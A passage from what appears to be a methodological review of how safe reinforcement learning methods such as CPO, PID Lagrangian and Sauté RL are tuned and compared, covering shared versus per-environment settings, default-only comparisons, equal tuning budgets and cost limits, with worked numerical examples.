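Milosevic and colleagues proposed methods that treat each violation as if it might end the episode. A violation reduces the agent's credit for present and future rewards, and a hyperparameter controls how strong the reduction is. They tested two such methods, VT-MPO and AS-SAC, in eight Safety-Gymnasium environments with five seeds. For the baselines, they used the settings from the original papers, on the grounds that those papers evaluated on the same environments.

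Borrowing settings takes little effort, and it prevents researchers from handicapping the methods they compare with their own, deliberately or not. Milosevic and colleagues also limited the tuning of their own methods, raising the strength from 0 to 0.9 over the first 500,000 steps in every environment. Choosing the strength separately for each environment could have changed the results enormously. On HalfCheetah, AS-SAC had a cost of 975 with a fixed strength of 0.005, and 2.2 with 0.05.

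Borrowed settings may not suit new conditions. The MPO-PID baseline combines the PID multiplier with MPO, an off-policy algorithm. Stooke and colleagues developed the PID multiplier with PPO, so gains that worked for them may not work here. MPO-PID met the cost limit of 25 in only two of the eight environments, with costs as high as 77, which could be due to the method or its gains.

The amount of training matters too. After a million steps, VT-MPO and AS-SAC, the two methods from Milosevic and colleagues, had costs of nearly 60 on Point Goal and over 300 on Car Button. The researchers then gave both methods three million steps in these environments, and AS-SAC's cost on Point Goal fell to 23.3. They report no such extension for the baselines. They also list results after ten million steps for the best algorithm in each environment from SafePO, another code library. All eight are within the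 limit, so a baseline that looks unsafe after a million steps may just need more training.

Milosevic and colleagues say that their method, VT-MPO, isn't free of tuning, and they did tune it in detail on a different problem. They used it to make simulated human bodies walk with little effort while keeping speed, joint torques and other quantities within set bounds. They searched extensively for the bounds that made the gait most similar to that of real people, and the best torque bound for the lower back differed between bodies. They then used the same measure of similarity to compare VT-MPO with an existing method. The search for bounds optimised this measure, although training did not, so the scores may be slightly optimistic. The two methods scored about the same, at 75.9% and 75.8% for the simplest body and 62.9% and 64.6% for the most complex.

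Other researchers give the baselines the same settings as one another or as the new method. Tomilin and colleagues did this in CRAX, but the shared clipping range held back three of four methods on Point Push. Shared settings make it easier to attribute a difference in results to the algorithms. However, they favor the methods they happen to suit, which are likely to include the new method if the settings were taken from it.

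An automatic search, like the one in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, finds values for each method separately, so researchers don't have to judge by eye when a baseline has been tuned enough. They still have to decide which settings to try.

A simpler option is to publish a baseline at more than one setting. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) includes SAC trained with a low and a high penalty for unsafe behaviour among its baselines. In one task, a vehicle has to follow a winding path without leaving its lane. With the low penalty, 1.8% of episodes were safe and the typical sideways error was 0.53 metres. With the high penalty, every episode was safe but the error was 1.11 metres. Publishing only one of these results would have misled readers about what a fixed penalty can do.

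Yun and colleagues' proposed method was also safe in every episode, with an error of 0.53 metres. It uses a model of the vehicle to replace any action from which the vehicle could no longer recover safely. If the model is accurate, safety doesn't depend on how well the agent has learned, so tuning mainly affects how closely the vehicle follows the path. In a test with a simulated quadrotor, applying the correction only after training still gave 100% safety, but tracking was 41–45% worse. They also gave one baseline, MPS, more time to recover than their own method, which favoured the baseline.

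### How CPO lost its lead

CPO's ranking differs greatly between papers. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues compared it with a Lagrangian method that they called primal-dual optimisation. In the tasks, a point robot, a four-legged robot or a humanoid had to run in a circle or gather objects. CPO kept approximately to the constraint limit in every environment. The Lagrangian method usually ended up within the limit, but did not consistently stay within it during training. Achiam and colleagues concluded that CPO was generally better at enforcing constraints, without losing reward.

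"Constrained Policy Optimization", the paper that introduced CPO, tunes its baseline. It makes the baseline as similar to CPO as possible and tries two learning rates for the Lagrange multiplier, 0.001 and 0.01. The higher rate worked better, so all the reported results use it. The multiplier normally starts at 0. In the point-robot environments, the paper also tries starting it at 1,000, which kept the agent safe but could reduce its reward substantially. The paper presents the difficulty of choosing these numbers as a reason to prefer CPO, which doesn't need them.

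Two years later, in the Safety Gym experiments, CPO violated the constraint far more than the two Lagrangian methods did. Ray and colleagues noted that this contradicted the 2017 finding. They attributed CPO's failure to approximation errors and inferred that the new environments were harder than those previously used to test CPO.

Biased tuning is an unlikely explanation, because Joshua Achiam was lead author on the CPO paper and co-wrote the Safety Gym paper. The training script released with Safety Gym also uses the same cost limit and the same target for the size of a policy update for every algorithm, and it changes the batch size and length of training only for the Doggo robot.

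The Lagrangian baseline had also changed, however. In the Safety Gym code, the multiplier starts at 1 instead of 0, its default learning rate is 0.05, and its update rule differs from the one used in 2017. An agent that is penalized from the start has less time to learn unsafe behavior. Because the environments and the baseline changed together, the two papers can't show how much each contributed to the reversal. Running the 2017 baseline in Safety Gym and the 2019 baseline in the original environments could separate the two effects.

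The ranking has varied since. In the experiments of Milosevic and colleagues, CPO met the limit in six of eight environments and MPO-PID in two. This is weak evidence that CPO is safer, because the underlying algorithms differ and the PID gains may be poor. But it does show that knowing "Lagrangian methods beat CPO" isn't enough to predict the results of another comparison.

### When tuning a baseline brings no gain

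*Saute RL* (2022) reports that the PID update brought no clear improvement even after much tuning, in contrast to the results of Stooke and colleagues. This is stronger evidence against the update than a poor result at the default settings would be, because a failure to adjust the gains can't explain it. How much stronger depends on which gains the search covered.

The newer results are mixed. In the navigation environments of Moghimi and Ávila Pires, adding PID with default gains to TD3 raised the number of environments with a cost below 25 from two to nine out of 16. Adding it to SAC left the number at five. Milosevic and colleagues tuned the gains for their walking task and still saw much larger swings with PID than with their own methods, though they don't list the gains they tried. Whether PID appears to help therefore depends partly on the underlying learning algorithm, which most reports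 of PID's success or failure do not vary.

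## What changes if each method must use one setting everywhere, or only its defaults?

Researchers could avoid arguments about who tuned what by agreeing in advance that each method must use the same setting in every environment. A stricter rule would ban tuning and require every method to use its default setting. Either rule would make it harder to tailor a method to a single environment. Most of the evidence about these rules comes from studies that measured only reward, so it is less clear how well they would work with a cost limit.

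### How much a method relies on tuning

*A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) measures how much a method gains from per-environment tuning. It defines a method's sensitivity as its average score when every environment has its own best setting, minus its average score when all environments share the best single setting.

The scores need a common scale, because a good setting earns far more reward in some environments than in others. For each environment e, Adkins and colleagues pool the results of all methods and settings and find the 5th and 95th percentiles, p5 and p95. The score of setting h is then:

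Γ(e, h) = (average reward of h in e − p5(e)) / (p95(e) − p5(e)).

A score of 0 matches the 5th percentile and a score of 1 matches the 95th. The reward is an average over the whole of training, so fast learning counts as well as the final result. With N environments, the sensitivity of a method is:

Φ = (1/N) Σ_e max_h Γ(e, h) − max_h (1/N) Σ_e Γ(e, h).

The first term is the average result when each environment uses its own best setting, and the second is the best average result from using a single setting in every environment. Φ can't be negative, and it is zero if one setting is best everywhere.

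Here is an example with invented numbers. In environment A, p5 is 10 and p95 is 110. In environment B, they are 1,000 and 5,000.

| Setting | Reward in A | Score in A | Reward in B | Score in B | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.90 | 2,000 | 0.25 | 0.575 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.30 | 4,800 | 0.95 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 80 | 0.70 | 3,800 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Per-environment tuning picks setting 1 in A and setting 2 in B, for an average of 0.925. Setting 3 has the highest average of any single setting, 0.70, although it isn't the best in either environment. The sensitivity is 0.925 − 0.70 = 0.225.

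Noise inflates this measure of sensitivity. Suppose ten settings are equally good in each of five environments, and every score has a standard error of 0.1. In each environment, the setting with the best score will look about 0.154 better than it is. Averaging over the five environments reduces the noise, so the setting with the best average will look only about 0.069 better than it is. The measured sensitivity will be the difference, about 0.085, even though the true value is zero. A comparison with three seeds per setting could easily have this much noise.

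Adkins and colleagues point out that adding easy environments, where every setting does well, could make a method look less sensitive to its settings. In safe reinforcement learning, adding environments where the cost limit doesn't bind would likewise make constraint satisfaction look less sensitive to the settings.

### Better scores that depended on more tuning

Adkins and colleagues applied the measure to PPO and six variants. Each variant rescales one quantity that PPO uses, such as the agent's observations or the advantage (an estimate of how much better an action was than the policy's usual behaviour). Many PPO implementations rescale quantities this way, and one argument for it is that it makes the algorithm easier to tune.

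The study varied four hyperparameters: two learning rates, the entropy coefficient and λ, which is much like the GAE λ in CRAX. Each took five values, giving 625 settings. Every setting was run 200 times in each of five Brax environments, where simulated bodies learn to move, for more than 4.3 million runs in total.

All three ways of rescaling the advantage raised both PPO's score under per-environment tuning and its sensitivity. Sensitivity rose more than the score for the two that divide the advantage by the spread of recent returns, but less than the score for the most common one, which subtracts the average advantage in each batch of data and divides by the standard deviation.

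This difference can reverse a ranking. A method's best single-setting score equals its tuned score minus its sensitivity. The two variants that divide by the spread of returns therefore beat plain PPO when each environment has its own setting, but lose to it when all five share one. A paper that used only per-environment tuning would report an improvement that people who can't tune wouldn't get.

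No variant both raised the score and clearly lowered the sensitivity. Rescaling the observations may have lowered sensitivity slightly, but the confidence intervals were too wide to tell. The results might differ in environments with more varied rewards, though dropping any one of the five environments left the overall results mostly unchanged.

These variants matter for safe reinforcement learning because many of its methods build on PPO. OmniSafe, for example, has separate options for standardising the reward advantage and the cost advantage. The tasks Adkins and colleagues used had no costs, so their results don't show whether such options make constraint satisfaction more dependent on tuning.

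Two methods can have the same sensitivity but need very different amounts of tuning. Adkins and colleagues therefore also count how many hyperparameters need tuning per environment to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. Some PPO variants gained little after three of the four hyperparameters were tuned, while others kept improving with each one. For a safe method, it would help to know whether tuning one hyperparameter, such as the multiplier's step size, is enough or whether most of them need tuning.

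### Choosing one setting for all environments

The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark, which Patterson and colleagues introduced, turns the single-setting rule into a procedure:

1. Run every setting in every environment a few times, for instance with three seeds.
2. Put the scores on a common scale. A run's score becomes the share of all runs in that environment, across methods and settings, that did worse.
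3. For each method, pick the setting with the highest average score across the environments.
4. Run that setting again in every environment with many more seeds, such as 100, and report these results.

The last step is feasible because each method has only one setting left to run. It also reduces selection bias, since the reported results come from new runs.

Patterson and colleagues wanted an alternative to per-environment tuning because it can misrank algorithms when each setting gets few runs. In their simulated papers on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-jointed arm, per-environment tuning put the four algorithms in the wrong order 47% of the time with three runs per setting. The share fell to 31% with ten runs, 22% with 30 and 1% with 100.

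They then simulated 10,000 papers that followed the four steps, with three runs per setting for tuning and 250 for the final test. The overall order was correct in all of them. The procedure took about 1,760 processor hours, compared with about 2,210 for per-environment tuning with ten runs per setting.

However, the 47% refers to the order in one environment, while the perfect record refers to an average over six, which is less noisy. Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure is less consistent for individual environments. This is a drawback for safety claims, because a violation in one environment matters even if the average looks good.

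The single-setting rule also exposed a failure that per-environment tuning had hidden. DeepQ, a variant of DQN with a different loss function, looked reliable when it was tuned separately for each environment. With one setting for all six, it did worse than random actions in Cliff World and Lunar Lander. That setting had the best average because it did well in the other four environments. The ranking of the four algorithms stayed the same in this experiment, so the ranking alone would not have revealed the problem.

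Whether such a failure should count against a method is debatable. An engineer who can tune safely in a good simulator cares about how well the method works after tuning. Someone who has to train on a real robot may not be able to tolerate the violations that a search would cause, so a single-setting result is a better guide for them. The rule can also be too strict to separate methods. None of the algorithms that Patterson and colleagues tested did well across environments with one setting.

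### Adding a cost limit

The four steps need changes to handle a constraint. To illustrate, the next table adds invented costs to the three settings in the earlier example, with a cost limit of 25.

| Setting | Score in A | Cost in A | Score in B | Cost in B | Average score | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 22 | 0.25 | 18 | 0.575 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 35 | 0.95 | 23 | 0.625 | 29 |
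| 3 | 0.70 | 16 | 0.70 | 31 | 0.70 | 23.5 |

With per-environment tuning, the researcher still picks setting 1 in A and setting 2 in B. Both are within the limit, so the paper reports a safe method with a score of 0.925. Under the original procedure, the researcher picks setting 3, which has the highest average score but breaks the limit in B. Averaging the costs doesn't reveal the violation, because the low cost in A offsets the high cost in B and setting 3 appears to pass with an average of 23.5.

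The third step therefore has to check the limit separately in every environment:

among the settings with Ĉ(e, h) ≤ d(e) for every e, choose the one with the highest average Γ(e, h).

Here Ĉ(e, h) is the measured cost of setting h in environment e, and d(e) is the cost limit in that environment. Only setting 1 qualifies, with an average score of 0.575. The gap between per-environment tuning and a single setting grows from 0.225 to 0.35, because a setting must now stay within the cost limit in both environments as well as score well. This check must use costs in their original units, because a setting could have a lower cost than 90% of all runs and still be over the limit.

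Without setting 1, no setting would pass in both environments, and the procedure would need another rule, such as choosing the setting that fails in the fewest environments. In a related test on reward, Patterson and colleagues selected settings by their worst environment instead of their average and got very similar results. Their test had no fixed limit to meet, so the result may not hold for costs.

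Spoor and colleagues found that Point Button needs about six times the penalty weight that Point Push does, so a fixed penalty would do badly if it had to use the same weight in every environment. Tuning the weight for each environment hides this weakness.

Requiring one setting to pass everywhere also makes false passes much rarer. In the earlier example, ten settings with a true cost of 27 and three seeds each had a 94% chance of producing at least one false pass. Suppose the same figures hold in each of eight environments and all errors are independent. With per-environment tuning, the method appears safe in all eight about 61% of the time. If one setting must pass in all eight, the chance that any of the ten does is about 1 in 8,000.

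The same strictness works against safe methods. With three seeds, a setting with a true cost of 23 in all eight environments would pass in every one only about 11% of the time. A Lagrangian method that holds its true cost at exactly 25 would do so only 0.4% of the time. A researcher could reduce this problem by using the first runs only to choose a setting and checking the limit in the final runs. With 100 seeds, the standard error falls to 0.5, which is small enough to tell a true cost of 23 from one of 27 almost every time. A method that sits exactly on the limit would still fail half the time in each environment, so it would need a tolerance or a lower training limit.

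### Running every method at its defaults

A ban on tuning is simpler and takes much less time and compute. The researcher runs each method at the default setting in its code and reports the result. Nobody can tune one method for months and another for an afternoon while preparing the comparison. Nobody searches through settings with noisy costs either, so each method has only one chance of a false pass in each environment.

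The main objection to comparing methods at their defaults is that the defaults already reflect earlier tuning. OmniSafe's release notes, as reproduced by Safety CLI, include an entry for improving one algorithm's performance and tuning its parameters. This is normal maintenance and benefits users, but a method whose developers tuned its defaults on Safety-Gymnasium has an advantage there over a method whose defaults came from somewhere else. CRAX's starting values, for instance, came from tasks with no cost limit.

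A default-only rule is least fair when the comparison includes a new method. A new method has no default until its developers choose one, and they usually do so after seeing results in the environments that will appear in their paper. The rule would then compare a freshly tuned method with older baselines that nobody had adjusted. The paper could truthfully report no tuning for the comparison, so the unequal effort would remain but be hidden.

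A default also reflects a judgement about how to trade reward against safety. OmniSafe's guide *Lagrangian Methods* explains that a large starting multiplier or learning rate sacrifices reward, while a small one risks constraint violations. Its developers say they chose a compromise. Another team could reasonably choose a different one for the same algorithm, so a table of default results would compare developers' preferences as well as their methods.

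Default settings differ between libraries. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* shows the multiplier starting at 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.035, whereas the Safety Gym code starts it at 1 with a rate of 0.05. The update rules also differ. "PPO-Lagrangian at its defaults" therefore doesn't identify a single baseline unless the paper also names the library and its version.

### What a default-only comparison looks like

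OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* reports a large comparison of this kind, with default settings, a cost limit of 25 and 10 million training steps. It covers 16 safe methods in 14 Safety-Gymnasium environments: the six with a speed limit, and eight in which the Point or Car robot steers to goals or presses buttons. For each of seven methods, the table counts the environments in which its average cost was 25 or less.

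| Method | Speed limit (of 6) | Navigation (of 8) | Total (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early termination (PPO) | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Sauté RL (PPO) | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| PID Lagrangian (PPO) | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| CPO | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| FOCOPS | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| P3O | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Only two of the 16 methods passed in all 14 environments, and both end the episode when the agent has used up its cost budget. In five environments, each had an average cost of exactly 25.00, which satisfies "at or below 25" but not the strict "below 25" that CRAX uses. Under the strict limit, no method would pass in all 14.

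Sauté RL's 12 passes are less impressive than they look. It had a negative reward in all four button environments, including the two where it met the limit. An agent can easily stay within the limit in these environments by not pressing any buttons.

The results are very different from those in CRAX, where Tomilin and colleagues also ran each method at one fixed setting. P3O had the most wins in CRAX and met the cost limit in 71% of results, but at OmniSafe's defaults it met the limit in only 4 of 14 environments and earned almost no reward in the navigation tasks. Sauté RL met the limit in 25% of results in CRAX and 86% at OmniSafe's defaults. The environments, code and settings all differ, and the agents in CRAX trained for 50 times as many steps, so it's impossible to tell how much of the change comes from the settings. But the two tables lead to opposite conclusions about which of these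 methods is more likely to meet a cost limit.

Some of the failures may be due to chance. PPO-Lagrangian's cost on the harder Point Goal task averaged 41.2 with a standard deviation of 61.0, and on the easier version it exceeded the limit by 0.8. The broad pattern is more reliable. With their defaults unchanged, the 16 methods met the limit in 91 of 96 results in the speed-limit environments but only 53 of 128 in the navigation environments. The speed limits do constrain the agents, since plain PPO had costs of 165 to 960 in those six environments.

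### Does OmniSafe use the same defaults in every environment?

A default-only comparison is also a single-setting comparison if the defaults are the same everywhere. OmniSafe reports that it uses one set of parameters across all environments, whereas Stable-Baselines3, a general reinforcement learning library, tailors its settings to each environment.

At the start of a training run, OmniSafe loads the method's general defaults from a configuration file. If the file also has an entry with the name of the environment, the values in that entry replace the general ones. Two runs at "the default setting" could therefore use different values, and the commands that started them would not show the difference. A researcher who wants to claim that a method used one setting throughout should check the file for such entries or publish the full list of values from each run.

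OmniSafe also changed the training length for one task. For the off-policy methods, it used results after 3 million steps on the Humanoid task instead of the usual 1 million. The developers had noticed that these methods never broke the constraint there, and suspected that the agent hadn't learned to run yet. The correction was sensible, because an agent that can't run can't exceed a speed limit. But the developers still adjusted a choice that affects the cost after looking at the results in one environment.

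For the on-policy methods, the benchmark script's default number of steps per update depends on the length of the run. It is 20,000 for runs of 10 million steps and 2,048 for runs of 1 million. Increasing this number helped more than any other change in the student project at Carleton College.

Settings tailored to an environment don't always lead to higher reward. OmniSafe's developers compared their implementations of PPO and TRPO with those in Stable-Baselines3 in the six speed-limit environments, without enforcing the limit. Each library earned more reward in six of the 12 comparisons. This is only weak evidence about tuning, because the libraries differ in more than their settings.

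### Defaults in an unfamiliar environment

Moghimi and Ávila Pires found that OmniSafe's defaults were generally the best values they tried for the baselines, but they tested in Safety-Gymnasium, the benchmark for which OmniSafe publishes its own results. The defaults did less well elsewhere. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) used four of OmniSafe's on-policy methods as baselines: CPO, CRPO, Sauté RL and a PID Lagrangian version of TRPO. One of its tests was SafeMetaDrive, a simulator in which a car drives a route through traffic. Each collision adds to the cost, which is limited to 1 per episode.

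In one paper, the baselines were difficult to train in the simulator at OmniSafe's defaults, and after some tuning, a lower target KL of 0.0005 stabilised them. The target KL limits how far the policy can move in one update. In CPO, it is the size of the trust region, so changing it could affect safety directly. The paper also describes OmniSafe's values as "well-optimized", which may still be true for the benchmark that the developers had in mind.

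A default-only rule would have required Mani and colleagues to publish the unstable baselines. They don't report costs at the defaults, so the size of the effect on constraint satisfaction is unknown. Whether the rule would have favoured their method or the baselines is also unclear. Their method adds a learned estimate of how soon the agent might do something unsafe to the same four algorithms, so a poor default could have hurt the versions with and without it.

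The addition has its own hyperparameters, for which Mani and colleagues had no defaults. In the Safety Gym tasks they used a safety horizon of 80 steps, compared with 40 in the other tasks, and a batch size of 5,000 instead of 512 because the larger batch worked better there. They chose these settings for groups of environments, which is milder than tuning for each one, but they took most of the baselines' settings from existing code.

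Tuning doesn't always fix an unstable baseline either. CVPO, an off-policy method, was unstable at its defaults on two other tasks, one in which a robot hand turns a pen and one in which a four-legged robot runs. A limited search for better values didn't fix this. CVPO may be unsuited to those tasks, or the search may have been too small.

### Can better defaults replace tuning?

If existing defaults are poor, researchers could build better ones. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, tested this by training 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets. They studied offline learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data, and measured only reward.

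An algorithm's new default came from pooling the best 10% of its runs in each of many environments. Each numerical hyperparameter was set to its median value in the pool, and each of the others to its most common choice. The idea is that good values lie in broad regions that overlap between environments, so a value near the middle should transfer better than the best value from any one environment.

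They tested the new defaults for six algorithms in 25 environments, building the default for each environment without data from that environment. Scores are scaled so that random actions score 0 and the policy that produced the recorded data scores 1. The figures are averages after dropping the highest and lowest quarter of the scores.

| Setting | Score |
|---|---|
| The library's existing defaults | 0.47 |
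| Defaults built from other environments | 0.70 |
| Full tuning in each environment | 0.93 |

The new defaults recovered half of the benefit of tuning without any trials in the new environment. This supports the single-setting rule, because one well-chosen setting can do fairly well in environments where nobody tuned it. A default-only comparison can also miss a lot, because at the existing defaults the algorithms scored only about half of what they could achieve.

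Omi and colleagues also checked how often each default fell in the region of good values for an environment. The existing defaults did so in 33% to 63% of cases, depending on the algorithm, compared with 61% to 83% for the new defaults and 52% to 63% for values drawn at random from the search range. Some existing defaults were therefore worse than random choices.

Default settings can make a comparison unfair if they lower some methods' scores more than others'. On 49 datasets, the algorithm IQL overtook BCQ once Omi and colleagues had tuned both. For the untuned versions, they had used the original developers' code with the recommended or closest published settings, as many papers do for their baselines. They conclude that transferred defaults are a good starting point but don't replace tuning when a comparison has to be accurate.

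It is uncertain how far this carries over to costs. Lagrangian methods kept their costs close to the limit across most settings in CRAX, so a transferred default may be enough for them to meet the limit, even if it loses reward. A transferred default is riskier for a fixed penalty weight or Sauté RL's budget discount, because the median of good values from other environments could easily be too lenient for the next one. Even a slightly lenient setting fails the constraint, whereas a setting that is slightly off for reward only lowers the score a little.

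### Separate environments for tuning and testing

Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, recommends tuning methods in one set of environments and comparing them only in another, ideally with no overlap. Early work on Atari games did this by reserving five games for tuning. Castro observes that this has become less common and that many papers now tune and report on the same games.

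Separating the development environments from the test environments fixes a weakness in both of the other rules. Under Castro's scheme, any default is acceptable as long as nobody chose it by looking at the test environments. Developers can tune a new method as much as they like in the development environments, and any advantage that exists only there will disappear in the test.

The choice of tuning environments then becomes very important. In a simulation, Patterson and colleagues tuned on two randomly chosen environments out of six and tested on all six. The ranking of the algorithms varied widely depending on which two were chosen, even with 100 runs per setting. In Lunar Lander, settings tuned on the other environments often did worse than random actions. Tuning on five or six varied environments would probably be more reliable than tuning on two, though the right number for safe reinforcement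 learning is unknown.

Castro shows that the ranking of DQN and a later algorithm, Rainbow, depends heavily on which Atari games are averaged, and recommends analysing each game separately. Separate analysis also suits constraints, since a cost limit has to hold in each environment.

A safe reinforcement learning benchmark would need limits that bind both in the environments used to choose settings and in those used to test them. For CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues ran their sweeps in three of the eight environments, so it would be natural to choose settings there and test in the other five. But in four of those five, PPO-Lagrangian stayed so far below the limit at the easiest level that a badly chosen setting might still pass.

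Splitting Safety-Gymnasium by type of task would be a much harder test. If OmniSafe's defaults are any guide, almost every setting of almost every method would meet the limit in the speed-limit environments, so a researcher who developed a method there would learn little about which settings would also meet it in navigation. For older baselines, no part of the benchmark is really unseen because their developers have used these environments for years, so a fair test may need a new simulator such as the driving one.

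## Does an equal tuning budget make the comparison fair?

Unlike the single-setting rule, an equal tuning budget allows each method its own setting in each environment, but no method gets more trials or computing time than another. This prevents the simplest kind of unfairness, where a new method gets ten trials and its baseline gets one. It is harder to decide what the budget should be measured in.

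### The protocol

Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, urged researchers to adopt habits that were already standard in automated machine learning. The new method and the baselines should have the same budget and search space, and the final test should use seeds that played no part in the tuning. Their recipe selects settings by reward alone, so a comparison with a cost limit needs an extra condition in the third step:

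1. Declare the search space: the hyperparameters that will vary in each method, and their ranges. If the training limit may differ from the limit in the results table, it belongs on this list.
2. Fix the budget, such as 30 settings per method in each environment, with three seeds per setting.
3. Fix a selection rule that uses both reward and cost, and decide what happens if no setting meets the limit.
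4. Run the search and apply the rule once.
5. Train the chosen setting again with new seeds, and report the reward and cost of those runs whether or not they meet the limit.

If the chosen setting fails in the last step, the researcher can't move on to the runner-up, because that would be a second selection based on the test results. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* describes a strict version of this rule. Tuning ended before the formal runs began, and afterwards nobody repeated a run because of its score or replaced a seed.

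Readers can check the first two steps only if papers report them. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined 50 randomly chosen papers on natural language processing. About 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched.

### Choosing by reward and cost

The usual rule selects the setting with the highest reward among those whose measured cost is within the limit, which favours settings whose measured cost is lower than their true cost. Requiring a margin below the limit reduces this problem. In the earlier example with three seeds, a setting with a true cost of 27 passes a limit of 25 about 24% of the time. If the measured cost must be at least one standard error below the limit, which here means about 22.1 or lower, the chance falls to 5%. But a safe setting with a true cost of 23 then passes 38% of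 the time instead of 76%, so the search will discard many good settings.

The winning setting depends on the weights in the penalised score from Bista's textbook. The sample code subtracts 10 points per unit of excess cost and 5 points times the violation rate. If that rate is a fraction between 0 and 1, a policy that always violates the constraint loses only 5 points for it, the same as for half a unit of excess cost. The penalties also matter less when rewards are large. In several of the speed-limit tasks, where rewards are around 3,000, a setting 20 units over the limit needs only a little over 200 extra points of reward to win. Researchers therefore have to fix the weights before the search, and probably rescale them for each environment.

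A rule can also use the share of episodes that exceed the limit instead of the average cost. Counting those episodes is safer than estimating the share from the mean and the spread. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that a normal distribution fitted to the costs of trained agents underestimated the share by a factor of about 30,000 on one task, where the real rate was roughly 1%, and about 2 million on another, where it was roughly 0.1%.

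### Why the winner needs new seeds

Eimer and colleagues measured how much worse a tuned result can get on new seeds. In one experiment, they tuned PPO on Acrobot with a budget of ten full training runs, using random search and DEHB, a search tool that starts many short runs and continues the promising ones. They then tested the chosen settings on ten new seeds (lower scores are better).

| Seeds per setting | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds |
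|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.6 | 341.3 | 77.8 | 136.8 |
| 3 | 76.2 | 381.1 | 88.2 | 98.8 |
| 5 | 79.3 | 465.1 | 89.2 | 116.8 |
| 10 | 156.0 | 464.8 | 108.3 | 100.1 |

DEHB looked better than random search when each setting was tuned on one, three or five seeds, but its settings did far worse on new seeds. Eimer and colleagues point out that it is therefore unfair to report a new method on its tuning seeds and the baselines on new ones. The table also shows that an equal budget doesn't make the comparison fair if the methods are tuned with different search tools. Eimer and colleagues measured only reward, so it is unknown whether constraint costs would change as much.

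Some recent papers on reward follow the advice closely. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) gives every method 30 trials with 20 seeds each, then trains the best setting 100 more times on most tasks. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 200 trials per search and keeps the tuning seeds separate from the evaluation seeds.

*Convex-Concave Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks all settings on ten seeds, reruns the top 12 on 300 new seeds, and reports the setting with the best average in the rerun. Because the same runs are used to choose the setting and to report its result, a small selection bias remains. If all 12 settings were equally good, the winner would look better than it is by about 0.09 standard deviations of a single run, compared with about 0.5 with ten seeds. For a cost with a standard deviation of 5, these errors are roughly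 0.5 and 2.6, so even the smaller one could matter for a method whose cost is right at the limit.

### Performance as a function of the budget

Any single budget is arbitrary, and the ranking may depend on it. Dodge and colleagues therefore proposed reporting the expected result for every budget up to the number of trials actually run. Suppose a researcher has tried N settings at random. The expected best score among n trials is approximately:

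E(n) = Σ_v v × [P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n].

Here v runs over the observed scores, P(V ≤ v) is the share of trials that scored v or less, and P(V < v) is the share that scored less than v. The best of n trials scores at most v only if all n do, so the shares are raised to the power n. The difference in the brackets is the chance that the best score is exactly v.

With scores of 10, 20 and 30 and a budget of two trials, the chances of each being the best score are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, so the expected best is 24.4. This is a little too low, because the formula allows the same trial to come up twice. The three possible pairs of different trials have best scores of 20, 30 and 30, which average 26.7. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the original estimator is biased and derived an unbiased one.

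Two methods with equal tuning budgets can switch ranks as the budget grows. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 tuning trials each of a neural network and logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on a task of rating the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had higher expected accuracy with fewer than about ten trials, and the neural network did with more. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2021) reports a similar reversal between CRR and BREMEN, two algorithms that learn from recorded data, once users could test eight policies.

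The curves are uncertain. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) provides confidence bands for them and finds that the median result at each budget is easier to estimate reliably than the mean. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) extrapolates beyond the trials already run by assuming that scores vary smoothly near the best setting. That assumption looks doubtful for a pass-or-fail label, which can flip with a tiny change in cost.

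### The best safe setting among n trials

The formula has no place for a cost limit. The following extension is an illustration rather than an established measure. Let A(v) be the share of trials that meet the limit with a reward above v, and B(v) the share that meet it with a reward of v or more. Then:

chance that the best safe reward is v = (1 − A(v))^n − (1 − B(v))^n.

If a fraction q of all trials meet the limit, the probability that none of n trials does is (1 − q)^n. Researchers also need to assign a value to that outcome, because a method has no reward to report if tuning finds no safe setting.

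Suppose 80% of method 1's settings are safe and earn a reward of 20, while only 20% of method 2's settings are safe but those earn 30. Suppose also that costs are measured accurately and that finding no safe setting counts as a reward of 0.

| Trials | Method 1: finds a safe setting | Method 1: expected reward | Method 2: finds a safe setting | Method 2: expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 16.0 | 20% | 6.0 |
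| 2 | 96% | 19.2 | 36% | 10.8 |
| 5 | almost 100% | 20.0 | 67% | 20.2 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 20.0 | 89% | 26.8 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 20.0 | 99% | 29.7 |

Method 2 overtakes method 1 on expected reward at five trials. A comparison that gave each method two trials would therefore favor method 1, and one that gave each method ten would favor method 2, though both treat the methods equally. At five trials, method 2's lead is slight, and it still has a one-in-three chance of finding no safe setting. If that failure is scored as −20 instead of 0, method 2 takes the lead at eight trials. It is therefore better to report the chance of finding a safe setting as a separate curve than to average it into the reward.

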